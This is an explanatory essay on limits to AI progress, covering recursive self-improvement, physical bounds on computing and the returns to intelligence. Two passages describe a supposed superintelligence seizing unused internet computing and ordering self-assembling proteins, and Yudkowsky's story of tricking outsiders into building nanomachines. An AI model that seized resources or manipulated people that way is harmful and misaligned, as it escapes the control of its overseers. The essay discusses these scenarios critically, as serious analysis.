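The claim that a quantity like computing speed will become infinite at a certain date is therefore incoherent. A forecast of a steep rise that stops at a finite height is coherent, although it may well be false. If some limit stopped the worked example when A reached a million, the equation would still have been right for all but the last day and a half of the four years. Growth can also be dramatic without any change in the shape of the curve. Ord notes that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress.

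### Extending a curve

A trend may stop long before it changes the world. In *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann complains that believers in the singularity extend Moore's law indefinitely and apply it to fields where it never held. In 2002 people could send a computer two bits a minute through a brain interface, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 people would communicate this way as fast as they speak. Nordmann jokes that at that rate computers would soon transmit our thoughts before we think them. The enthusiasts ignored how hard people had to concentrate to send each bit, an obstacle engineers could not remove without knowing much more about how thoughts correspond to brain processes.

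Nordmann also doubts that technology has been speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer, while child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, born in 1956, thinks he has seen less change. The comparison depends on which inventions one lists and how one weights them, so it can't settle whether progress has accelerated. But it counts more against Kurzweil, who relies on the historical trend, than against Good, who expected a new cause of growth.

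Brooks gives a cleaner example in his essay for MIT Technology Review. While raising money for his laboratory, he used to show sponsors how much storage an iPod costing up to $400 had: 10 gigabytes in 2002, 20 in 2003, 40 in 2004, 80 in 2006 and 160 in 2007. Extending the series to 2017 gave him 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone that year had 256. His figure assumes a doubling every year. His own data show four doublings in five years, which would give about 41,000 gigabytes, still 160 times the actual figure. Growth stopped because the devices could already hold any reasonable person's music, photos and videos, so nobody had much reason to pay for more. Brooks concludes that an exponential trend can end either at a physical limit or when continuing it no longer makes economic sense. Buyers of AI may not be satisfied as easily, because a more capable system can take on work that the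 previous one could not do.

Walsh objects that AI research itself may have diminishing returns. A system could improve itself infinitely many times and still not get very far. If the first improvement adds 50 per cent to its original intelligence, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total never passes double the starting value. Walsh also thinks that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. In 2016 he pointed out that deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech without improving deep learning itself. That evidence is now out of date, since AI systems write much of the code for their successors, but his arithmetic is still right.

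Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and warier. He adds that this difficulty comes from the pond, so replacing human researchers with machines won't change it. Given this, he considers the growth some authors expect to be extraordinary. In one model by Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in the first 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

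His evidence also includes a survey of computer chess, computer Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale. Ord explains that chess and Go ratings are logarithms of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds of winning. A steady rise in rating therefore means that a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Walsh makes the same point against the other side, noting that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if one measures its logarithm. But taking the logarithm doesn't remove an infinity, because when a quantity becomes infinite, its logarithm does too.

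Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, accepts that AI systems are speeding up AI research but expects friction to keep progress closer to linear. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* notes that a researcher gains a lot from directing three or four AI agents, and that some people can use 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI systems that hand out the tasks to run into the same problem. Similar agents also tend to propose similar solutions. Thorstad gives the general rule for such bottlenecks, which is that if nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't speed up, the whole process is only ten times as fast.

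All these critics expect the curve to bend into an S, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and then levels off. The simplest such curve has the equation

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where K is the height at which it levels off. While A is tiny compared with K, the second term hardly matters and growth looks exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms cancel and growth stops. Lambert remarks that the bottom of every S-shaped curve "feels like an exponential".

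But we can learn almost nothing about K from the early part of the curve, and K may be enormous. By Thorstad's figures, the number of transistors in the best chips rose about 33 million times, from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad cites these numbers to argue that intelligence can't have grown in proportion to hardware, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Still, even if Moore's law had ended in 2022, the technology would have gone a very long way before diminishing returns stopped it. An enthusiast who projects the curve upwards and a sceptic who predicts that it will soon flatten are both making claims about K, and both need evidence other than the curve itself.

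### Whether today's feedback sustains itself

Economists have begun to measure the feedback directly. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI progress could keep accelerating if nobody added more human researchers or chips. In the growth equation, this means asking whether r is above 1 when all outside inputs stay fixed. They break the feedback into three links and multiply their strengths. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

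The first link runs from research to better algorithms. Each year, research inputs have roughly tripled and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third, so they put this link's strength at 1. The second runs from better algorithms to more capable AI. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate that the score rises by 6.5 points whenever algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The third runs from more capable AI back to research. They have almost no direct evidence for this link, so they calculate how strong it would have to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent.

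Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so the true value is probably lower. They conclude that the feedback does not yet sustain itself, but it seems to be getting stronger, and they do not rule out its crossing the threshold soon.

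I would not put much weight on the gap between 9 and 15 per cent, because the threshold changes a lot with the first link. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Changing only that number lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. Another estimate in the paper, 2.5 times a year, raises it to about 18 per cent. Research inputs have probably grown faster lately too, which would also raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months.

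Even if AI falls short of the threshold, its progress may not slow down soon, because companies keep adding chips and people. Passing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration either. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of its own development that are easy to test and then is held back by the rest. And if a program already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, however intelligent it is.

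## How much computing physics allows

Once a program runs as efficiently as it can, more capability requires more computing. Computers store data in matter and need energy to change it, so the laws of physics limit how much computing is possible with a given amount of matter, energy and time. Physicists have calculated several of these limits, and all are far above what any existing machine can do.

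### The heat from erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must release some heat whenever it erases a bit, the smallest unit of information, which is either 0 or 1. To erase a bit is to set it to 0 whatever it was before. Afterwards, nobody can tell from the bit itself what it used to be. But the basic laws of physics don't let two different pasts lead to exactly the same present, so the difference must survive somewhere else. It passes into the random motion of the surrounding atoms, which is heat. The smallest possible amount is

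E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature measured from absolute zero, k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per degree), and ln 2 is about 0.69. In a warm room, at 300 degrees above absolute zero, the minimum is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, as Takahashi notes in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, is enough to erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the formula in 2012 by pushing a microscopic glass bead from one laser trap into another. The more slowly they moved the bead, the closer the heat came to Landauer's minimum.

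Cooling a computer would save energy only if its surroundings were also cold, as in deep space. According to the formula, a computer at 3 degrees above absolute zero would release a hundredth as much heat per bit as one at room temperature. But in a warm room, a refrigerator would have to pump that heat out, and even a perfect refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel the saving.

### Speed, memory and distance

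Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin worked out in 1998 how fast any physical system can compute. To perform an operation, a system has to pass from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. In quantum mechanics, a system with one exact energy never visibly changes. Change happens when a system combines several energies, because the corresponding waves drift out of step, and they drift faster the further apart the energies are. One operation therefore takes at least

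t = h/(4E)

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. One joule allows at most 6 × 10³³ operations a second. The system doesn't have to use this energy up, just as a flywheel needs energy to spin but doesn't consume it by spinning.

The limit on memory comes from a thought experiment about black holes that Jacob Bekenstein published in 1981. Suppose somebody drops a box full of information into a black hole. The box's entropy, a measure of how many different states its contents could be in, disappears from the outside world. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy never falls, so the black hole's own entropy has to grow by at least as much. How much it must grow depends on the size and energy of the box. Bekenstein concluded that a sphere of radius R and total energy E can hold at most

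I = 2πRE/(ħc ln 2)

bits, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, this comes to about 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Light travels 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, and no signal travels faster. A processor running at two billion cycles a second can therefore send a signal at most 15 centimetres in one cycle. A message to the far side of the Earth takes at least 67 thousandths of a second over the surface. Takahashi points out that this limits how fast a mind spread over a large area can respond as a single agent. To decide something within a thousandth of a second, it can consult only computers within 150 kilometres. It could station copies of itself around the world to react locally, but the copies would need time to reach agreement.

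### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the MIT physicist Seth Lloyd applied these limits to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. A kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by Einstein's formula E = mc². Putting that into the Margolus-Levitin formula gives about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Bremermann's limit, an older figure, is a quarter of this. To estimate the memory, Lloyd counted the distinguishable states that radiation with this much energy could take in a litre. The result was about 10³¹ bits, far less than Bekenstein's bound allows.

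The number is an upper limit on the speed of any computer with this mass and volume, not a design for one. Lloyd calculates it by assuming that all the mass has become energy and that all the energy is used for computing. In an ordinary computer, nearly all the energy is in the mass of the atoms and isn't used for computing. Lloyd's machine would be a ball of radiation at more than half a billion degrees, with as much energy as a 20-megaton hydrogen bomb. Nobody knows how to contain or program it. Each bit would also change about ten billion times in the time light takes to cross the machine, so its parts would have to work almost independently.

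### Computing without erasing

Landauer's minimum applies only to operations that destroy information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. When it outputs 0, the input could have been any of three pairs, and the gate has destroyed the information about which one it was. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The controlled-NOT gate, for example, takes two bits, leaves the first alone and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying the gate again undoes the change.

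In 1973 Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed that a reversible machine can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. The reversible machine keeps all its intermediate results, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards. Running backwards undoes each step, so the memory that held the intermediate results becomes blank again without being erased. In principle, the machine can give off as little heat as one likes.

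Reversible computing takes more time, memory and equipment. Running the calculation backwards roughly doubles the number of steps, and the machine needs room for all the intermediate results. In most proposed designs, the heat per operation falls only in proportion to the speed, so cutting it to a tenth means running at a tenth of the speed. Doing the same work in the same time then takes ten times as many chips. Correcting errors also produces heat, because it requires erasing the information about what went wrong.

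*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) points out that learning uses up blank memory. A machine could use controlled-NOT gates to copy facts about its surroundings into blank bits while releasing almost no heat. But something has to supply those bits, and a machine that reuses its own memory has to erase it first. Landauer's minimum therefore applies once the energy needed to provide blank bits is counted. An AI with finite memory can't keep learning forever without using that energy, although in principle it needn't do so for every step of its thinking.

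### How far today's chips are from the limits

Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, draws up to 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second on 16-bit numbers, so it uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per FLOP. Its successor, Blackwell, uses about two-thirds as much energy per FLOP at the same precision.

To compare this with Landauer's minimum, we need the number of bits a FLOP destroys, which Takahashi estimates at between N and N log N for N-bit numbers, or 16 to 64 bits in this case. He gives 10⁻¹⁸ joules as the minimum for a 10-bit FLOP, but his own inputs give a tenth of that or less. The table uses a mass of about a kilogram for the H100.

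| Quantity | Limit | H100 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat per 16-bit FLOP, without reversible computing | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules | 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules | 6 to 7 orders of magnitude |
| Operations a second in one kilogram | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁵ FLOP | about 35 orders of magnitude |
| Bits stored in one kilogram and one litre | 10³¹ (Lloyd), 10⁴² (Bekenstein) | 6 × 10¹¹ | 19 or 30 orders of magnitude |

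The gap in speed is somewhat overstated, because one FLOP consists of many elementary operations. Still, Lloyd's number is too far beyond today's computers to be informative about the coming decades. Landauer's minimum is the more useful limit for machines that resemble today's.

Even that gap could close within decades if progress stays exponential. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5 times a year over six decades. If energy efficiency improved at that rate, conventional chips would reach Landauer's minimum in about 40 years. Further growth in computing would then require reversible computing or more power.

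### Simulated workers on a sunlit planet

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research institute Epoch AI consider it "very unlikely" that physical limits could stop AI from causing explosive economic growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30 per cent in a year. They write that physical limits alone seem to allow 10⁴⁰ FLOP a year on Earth. They assume that simulating a human brain takes 10²³ FLOP a year, so this would be enough for 10¹⁷ simulated workers, or over ten million for every person alive. They estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run perhaps 100 million of them.

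They give no derivation alongside the 10⁴⁰, but it can be checked. Over a year, it comes to 3.2 × 10³² FLOP a second, which would take 3.2 × 10¹⁷ H100s drawing 2.2 × 10²⁰ watts. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, so even if all of it powered the chips without loss, they would have to be roughly 2,000 times as efficient as an H100. (Erdil and Besiroglu use a higher speed for the H100, which it reaches with 8-bit numbers, and this lowers the factor to about 450.) Chips that efficient would still release about 2,000 times Landauer's minimum per 16-bit FLOP. The claim is therefore within the physical limit, even without reversible computing, but it requires closing about half the gap between the H100 and that limit, measured in orders of magnitude.

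It also requires computers that use less power than the brain. The absorbed sunlight would give each of 10¹⁷ workers 1.2 watts, while a human brain uses about 20. At 20 watts each, the same sunlight could run 6 × 10¹⁵ workers, which is still about 750,000 for every living person. We know physics allows thinking at 20 watts because the brain does it. No known law forbids thinking at one watt, but nobody has demonstrated it.

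All these numbers depend on how much computing it takes to simulate a brain. Erdil and Besiroglu's central estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, which a single H100 can already perform while drawing 35 times as much power as a brain. They also cite an estimate ten times as large. Even if both were a thousand times too low, physics would still allow far more simulated workers than there are people.

Erdil and Besiroglu claim only that physics wouldn't stop explosive growth early on. If output rose in proportion to the number of workers, seven more orders of magnitude of growth would take about 60 years at 30 per cent a year. If every simulated worker also needed as much energy as a person uses today, they allow only three or four orders of magnitude, which would take about 26 to 35 years at the same rate. A later section covers where that energy would come from and how its waste heat would affect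 the planet.

### Whether more computing would help enough

In the online essay *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen*, Hippke uses Landauer's limit to reach a more pessimistic conclusion. (AGI here means a machine that can match people across most kinds of thinking.) He assumes that reversible computing is impractical, that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing behind it, and that algorithms will eventually stop improving. On these assumptions, a few more points of intelligence might require ten times as much power, and growth would stop before a singularity.

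Hippke puts the energy cost of 10²² FLOP at about one euro, which is thousands of times more than physics requires. At Landauer's minimum, the computation would take at most about 2,000 joules, which costs around a hundredth of a cent. Hippke's estimate does assume a large improvement in chips, although a reader objected that it rested on existing technology. On H100s, the electricity would cost a few hundred euros.

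The assumption about intelligence is harder to test. Hippke says nobody knows whether anything much more intelligent than a human can exist, and that a scale on which people score 50 to 200 might end at 210. His critics answer that evolution built the brain from a limited range of materials and under pressures that often had little to do with intelligence, so it would be a strange coincidence if humans were near the top. That seems right, but we can't infer from it how far above us the top is. Another commenter notes that a machine no smarter than the best human, but a thousand times faster, would still transform the world.

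A computer could also use far more energy than a human brain while its electricity still cost less than human labor. According to one reply, it could use 10,000 times as much energy as a brain and still have an electricity bill below the minimum wage in many countries. Such a computer would draw 200 kilowatts, which costs about 20 dollars an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, so the claim holds only where wages are high or electricity is cheap. At 1,000 times the brain's energy, it would hold in many more places.

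### Dettmers and the limits of engineering

Erdil and Besiroglu say they can't think of a plausible case in which a fundamental physical limit, rather than an engineering limit, blocks growth early. Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks engineering limits are the ones that matter. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) argues that people who discuss superintelligence treat computing as an abstract idea. He traces this habit to Oxford philosophy and the rationalists of the San Francisco Bay Area, and says their whole misunderstanding comes from forgetting that "computation is physical" (quoted in Appel 2025, *Quoting Tim Dettmers*). That may be true of some people, but Erdil and Besiroglu base their argument on counts of joules and FLOPs, so a rebuttal needs other numbers.

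His stronger argument is about moving data. In The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026), he debated the question with Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego. Dettmers emphasised memory movement and the "von Neumann bottleneck", the delay that arises because computers keep their memory apart from their processor. Each second, an H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes from its main memory and perform about 990 trillion FLOP, so it needs to do some 300 FLOP with every byte it reads to stay busy. When a language model writes a word for a single user, it does only about one FLOP per byte, which would leave more than 99 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Companies avoid this by serving hundreds of users at once, so that each number fetched from memory is used for all of them, but this doesn't give any one user a faster answer.

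None of this comes close to a physical limit. Takahashi puts the energy of a single switch in a modern processor at about 10⁻¹⁷ joules, some 3,500 times Landauer's minimum. An H100 uses as much energy per FLOP as 70,000 such switches, partly because arithmetic takes many switches and partly because the chip has to move numbers along wires. Engineers can shorten the wires or move the memory closer, but such improvements are difficult, and some can be made only once. For example, going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers lets a chip do several times as many operations but leaves very few bits to cut.

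Fu, who leads the team at Together AI that writes low-level software for AI chips, replied that existing hardware still has a great deal of unused performance. According to the company, he thinks current AI systems are nowhere near their theoretical limits. He also argues that today's models don't yet reflect what the newest chips and clusters make possible, because developers trained them on older hardware.

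Fu is probably right about the unused performance, but it is limited too. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that an AI chip does useful work at 40 per cent of its maximum speed. Perfect software could then make it 2.5 times as productive, or ten times if the true figure is 10 per cent. That could matter a great deal for whether companies can build AGI soon, but it is a small part of the million-fold gap between chips and Landauer's minimum, and Fu's argument doesn't show that anyone can close the rest.

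Dirk Bruere, a reader of Dettmers's post, raised a different objection, that it discusses the limits of present chips but leaves out analogue hardware such as memristors, components that store a number as an electrical resistance. A grid of memristors can multiply numbers where it stores them, which avoids most of the data movement. Bruere says they promise to be orders of magnitude more efficient. They may not achieve that, but a limit on one kind of chip may not apply to the next. Kurzweil made the same point about transistors and vacuum tubes.

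Dettmers had made an even broader claim in an older online comment. He wrote that the brain packs in computing many orders of magnitude more densely than any classical computer people will ever be able to design. He argued that a silicon structure that dense would overheat, and that even if engineers could cool it, too many of the chips would be faulty. Memory makers do struggle with both problems whenever they stack another layer. But problems with silicon and factories don't show that no future design could match the brain, which is itself a physical object that computes at that density.

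Better chips are also only one source of growth. Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on computing hardware grew about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. Multiplied by three for better algorithms and by 1.5 for better hardware, this gives roughly an elevenfold gain each year. If chips stopped improving and the rest continued, the gain would still be 7.5-fold. That couldn't last long, because ten years of such growth would multiply spending almost ten thousand times. Dettmers's argument is therefore more about how long the growth can last than about whether it can continue for the next few years.

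### Neither omniscient nor omnipotent

Genewein and colleagues take Dettmers's concern seriously. They warn that as models grow, chips could spend most of their time moving data, with diminishing returns unless engineers develop new kinds of hardware or faster connections. They still think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together.

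But they state that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent" and list its fundamental limits in a table. The physical ones are the speed of light, Landauer's minimum, Bremermann's limit and Bekenstein's bound. Experiments that no simulation can replace must run in real time. Some arrangements of matter may be impossible to make with finite space and energy, and building the others takes time and materials. Measurements have finite precision, so even a perfect reasoner would lack some information it needs. The last two entries are mathematical and concern problems that are hard or impossible for any computer, however fast.

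Elsewhere in the report, they list some of the feats people expect from superintelligence, including curing ageing, rearranging matter at will with nanobots, uploading human brains and building a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. They write that progress far beyond human level would not guarantee that machines could do any of these things. This contradicts the claim that advanced technology can do anything, and it comes from a company that is trying to build AGI.

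They don't claim that the limits rule these feats out either. They admit that the table doesn't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Landauer's formula gives the least energy a calculation needs if we know how many bits it must erase, but nobody knows how much computing it would take to cure ageing, or whether a lack of computing is the main obstacle.

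## What more intelligence cannot find out without experiments

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, thinks the main obstacle to curing ageing is a lack of experiments. In *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium, he coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that thinking alone can solve such problems. He accepts that machines will probably become smarter than people, but says "not much" would happen the day after they did.

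Kelly quotes a scenario from believers in the singularity. A new superintelligence takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours, and a few hours later it works out how proteins fold. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and within two days it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine, which can build better ones. Kelly objects that this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody can find out how the body works just by reading all the scientific literature, because the literature doesn't contain enough data. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks.

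### What a falling apple can show

Yudkowsky (2008) makes the opposing case with a story, *That Alien Message*. The stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern that encodes a binary message. After a month and a half, the message has delivered about four million bits, which form a picture of a world with different physics. Another picture follows every ten years. The people in the story, whose average IQ is 140, work out the geometry and much of the physics of that world. Much later, they get onto the senders' internet and trick somebody there into mixing proteins that assemble into tiny machines, much as in the scenario Kelly quotes. The senders suspect nothing because half a billion years of human planning have taken only three days in their world.

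Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He accepts that one bit of data can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Even with this limit, twenty well-chosen yes-or-no observations could pick out one hypothesis from a million, and a single webcam frame contains millions of bits.

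The bits also have to be relevant to the question, as Yudkowsky himself says. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for an apple falling one metre differ by at most about a billionth of a metre, so no webcam could show which theory is right. Yudkowsky claims only that relativity would be under consideration, perhaps as a less likely hypothesis than Newton's theory. Astronomers needed measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing close to the Sun to choose between the two.

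His story also shows why data matter. After ten years of analysis, the best minds on Earth still have two theories of the first picture, and the first 128 bits of the second picture count heavily in favour of one of them. The third picture then forces a major revision of the physics. But Kelly surely goes too far when he writes that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. They might find something in the old data that everyone else had missed.

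### Forecasts and searches

For some problems, we can calculate how little a huge improvement would help. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose an error grows by a factor of e (about 2.7) in each period τ. A forecast that starts with an error δ is then useful until the error reaches the largest tolerable size, Δ, which takes

t = τ ln(Δ/δ)

Measuring the starting conditions of a chaotic system a million times more precisely lengthens the forecast by about 14 times the period in which errors grow by a factor of e, because ln 1,000,000 is about 14. If errors in a weather forecast grew by that factor every day, the improvement would add two weeks. The orbits of the inner planets are also chaotic, but errors there take roughly five million years to grow by the same factor, so the improvement would add about 70 million years.

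Chaos limits forecasting more than control. When somebody balances a broom on one hand, any small tilt grows exponentially, and nobody could calculate which way the broom will be leaning a minute later. But the person can keep it upright by watching it and moving their hand.

Faster computers can also be of little help with searches. Suppose a problem consists of yes-or-no choices, and the only way to solve it is to try every combination. Each extra choice doubles the work. A computer that tries a billion combinations a second needs about one second for 30 choices, 13 days for 50, and 40 trillion years for 100. A computer 10³⁰ times as fast could handle only about 100 more choices in the same time, because 10³⁰ is roughly 2¹⁰⁰. It would need about a second for 130 choices and 51 trillion years for 200.

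These are worst cases. People solving a sudoku don't try every way of filling the grid, because each number rules out many others. Software uses the same kind of shortcut to solve many practical problems with hundreds of thousands of yes-or-no choices. A more intelligent machine might find shortcuts that people have missed, which would help far more than a faster processor.

Nobody has proved that even the hardest of these problems lack a shortcut. In 3SAT, a problem computer scientists often study, the task is to find out whether any combination of values meets every condition in a list. Each condition involves at most three yes-or-no variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method for solving 3SAT takes at least 2^(εn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables and ε is a fixed number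 above zero. Researchers have used this proposal, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, to derive limits for hundreds of other problems.

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that appear to refute it. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the number of steps is 2 raised to a power proportional to

n log log n / √(log n)

This grows slightly more slowly than n, so the number of steps eventually falls below 2^(εn) for every ε. Both results are preprints, and specialists differ in how confidently they describe them. Genewein and colleagues call them candidate refutations, and *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) mentions preprints that "claim to refute" the hypothesis. Brunner and colleagues treat the hypothesis as false, and *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) already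 uses the new algorithms to solve another problem faster.

Even if both proofs are right, nobody will be able to use these algorithms. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates how many variables a problem must have before Anthropic's method beats the best older ones. With his improvements, the estimate for general 3SAT is about 2^8,600,000,000. He also argues that no algorithm built on the same plan could beat the older methods below about 2^6000 variables, which is far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

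A weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, is still plausible. It rules out any method whose running time has an exponent that grows only as the problem's length raised to a fixed power below 1, such as 0.99. Brunner and colleagues show that many limits derived from the old hypothesis also follow from this one, with slightly smaller exponents. AI seems to have overturned a mathematical limit that experts had relied on for a quarter of a century, which is a good reason not to treat an unproven conjecture as a firm limit like the speed of light. But the result hasn't made any search of practical size easier.

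### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024) asks how much extra intelligence would help with different kinds of work. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and used to be a biologist, imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and can order materials and direct experiments. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

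Amodei rejects the idea that a highly intelligent AI would transform the world within seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. Intelligence, he writes, "isn't magic fairy dust". He also rejects the idea that such an AI would add very little. He wants to ask how much more intelligence would add to output, as economists do for one more worker or machine. Extra intelligence helps little when something else is scarce, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

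Amodei lists five things that can limit what intelligence achieves. The first is the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. The second is missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Third, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict much better than people already can. Fourth, laws, habits and the duty not to harm people slow down work such as clinical trials. The fifth is the laws of physics, including the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

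Amodei treats only the laws of physics as absolute. In his view, intelligence can find ways around many of the other obstacles over time. An AI might develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals, design a bigger particle accelerator, or help to improve the system of clinical trials. The main question for him is how quickly this happens and in what order.

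His own guess is that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the first 5 to 10 years after such an AI arrives. He argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, and that AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. A small number of researchers make them, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or lengthy experiments. Many of the discoveries could have been made earlier. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Part of what they lacked was an idea, which is good evidence against Kelly's stronger statements.

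Amodei is open to the possibility of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical about 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in 10 is the same average rate. His reason is that experiments and equipment impose a delay that working in parallel cannot remove. Ten years allows several rounds of experiments, each of which can involve thousands of projects, whereas in a single year almost everything would have to work the first time.

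He still expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases within the decade and to reduce cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more. He also thinks it could prevent Alzheimer's disease and double the human lifespan. He leaves out mind uploading, which he considers possible in principle but probably too difficult for that period. He says these are all guesses, and as head of an AI company he has an interest in the optimistic ones. His argument from past discoveries also assumes that someone clever enough could make hundreds more. CRISPR shows that there was at least one such discovery to be made, but researchers can't tell how many remain.

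### How soon intelligence saturates

Konrad Körding, a neuroscientist, and Ioana Marinescu, an economist, put the same idea into an economic model. *The key detail everyone's getting wrong about AI and the economy* introduces it with an example from baseball. A batter with an infinitely intelligent brain would still miss some balls, because they are out of reach or too fast for human muscles. For a given body, more intelligence helps less and less and eventually stops helping, which Körding and Marinescu call intelligence saturation.

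Körding and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything people can do remotely, and a physical sector. Total output is

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where P is physical output, I is intelligence output and τ is the weight of the physical part. The number ρ determines how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually express this as an elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). If it is below 1, the two are complements, like cooks and kitchens, and output has a ceiling when one of them stays fixed. If it is above 1, there is no ceiling.

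Their central values are 0.6 for the elasticity and 0.2 for τ. If P and I both start at 1 and only I grows, the formula gives these results:

| Intelligence output | Total output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 10.5 |
| Infinite | 11.2 |

The first tenfold increase in intelligence more than quadruples total output, while going from 1,000 to infinity adds only about 6 per cent. Because the gains level off, intelligence alone cannot produce infinite growth, but an economy that became eleven times as productive without any more physical output would still be very different.

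The height of the ceiling is also very uncertain. Körding and Marinescu say that nobody has directly measured how well intelligence can replace physical work. They take their elasticity of 0.6 from studies of machines and workers in American manufacturing, and they choose τ partly for illustration. They also test elasticities of 0.5 and about 0.9. With τ unchanged, the first gives a ceiling of 5 times the starting output and the second a ceiling of millions of times, though output approaches the higher ceiling very slowly. We can use the model to see what people disagree about, but not to predict whether saturation will come soon.

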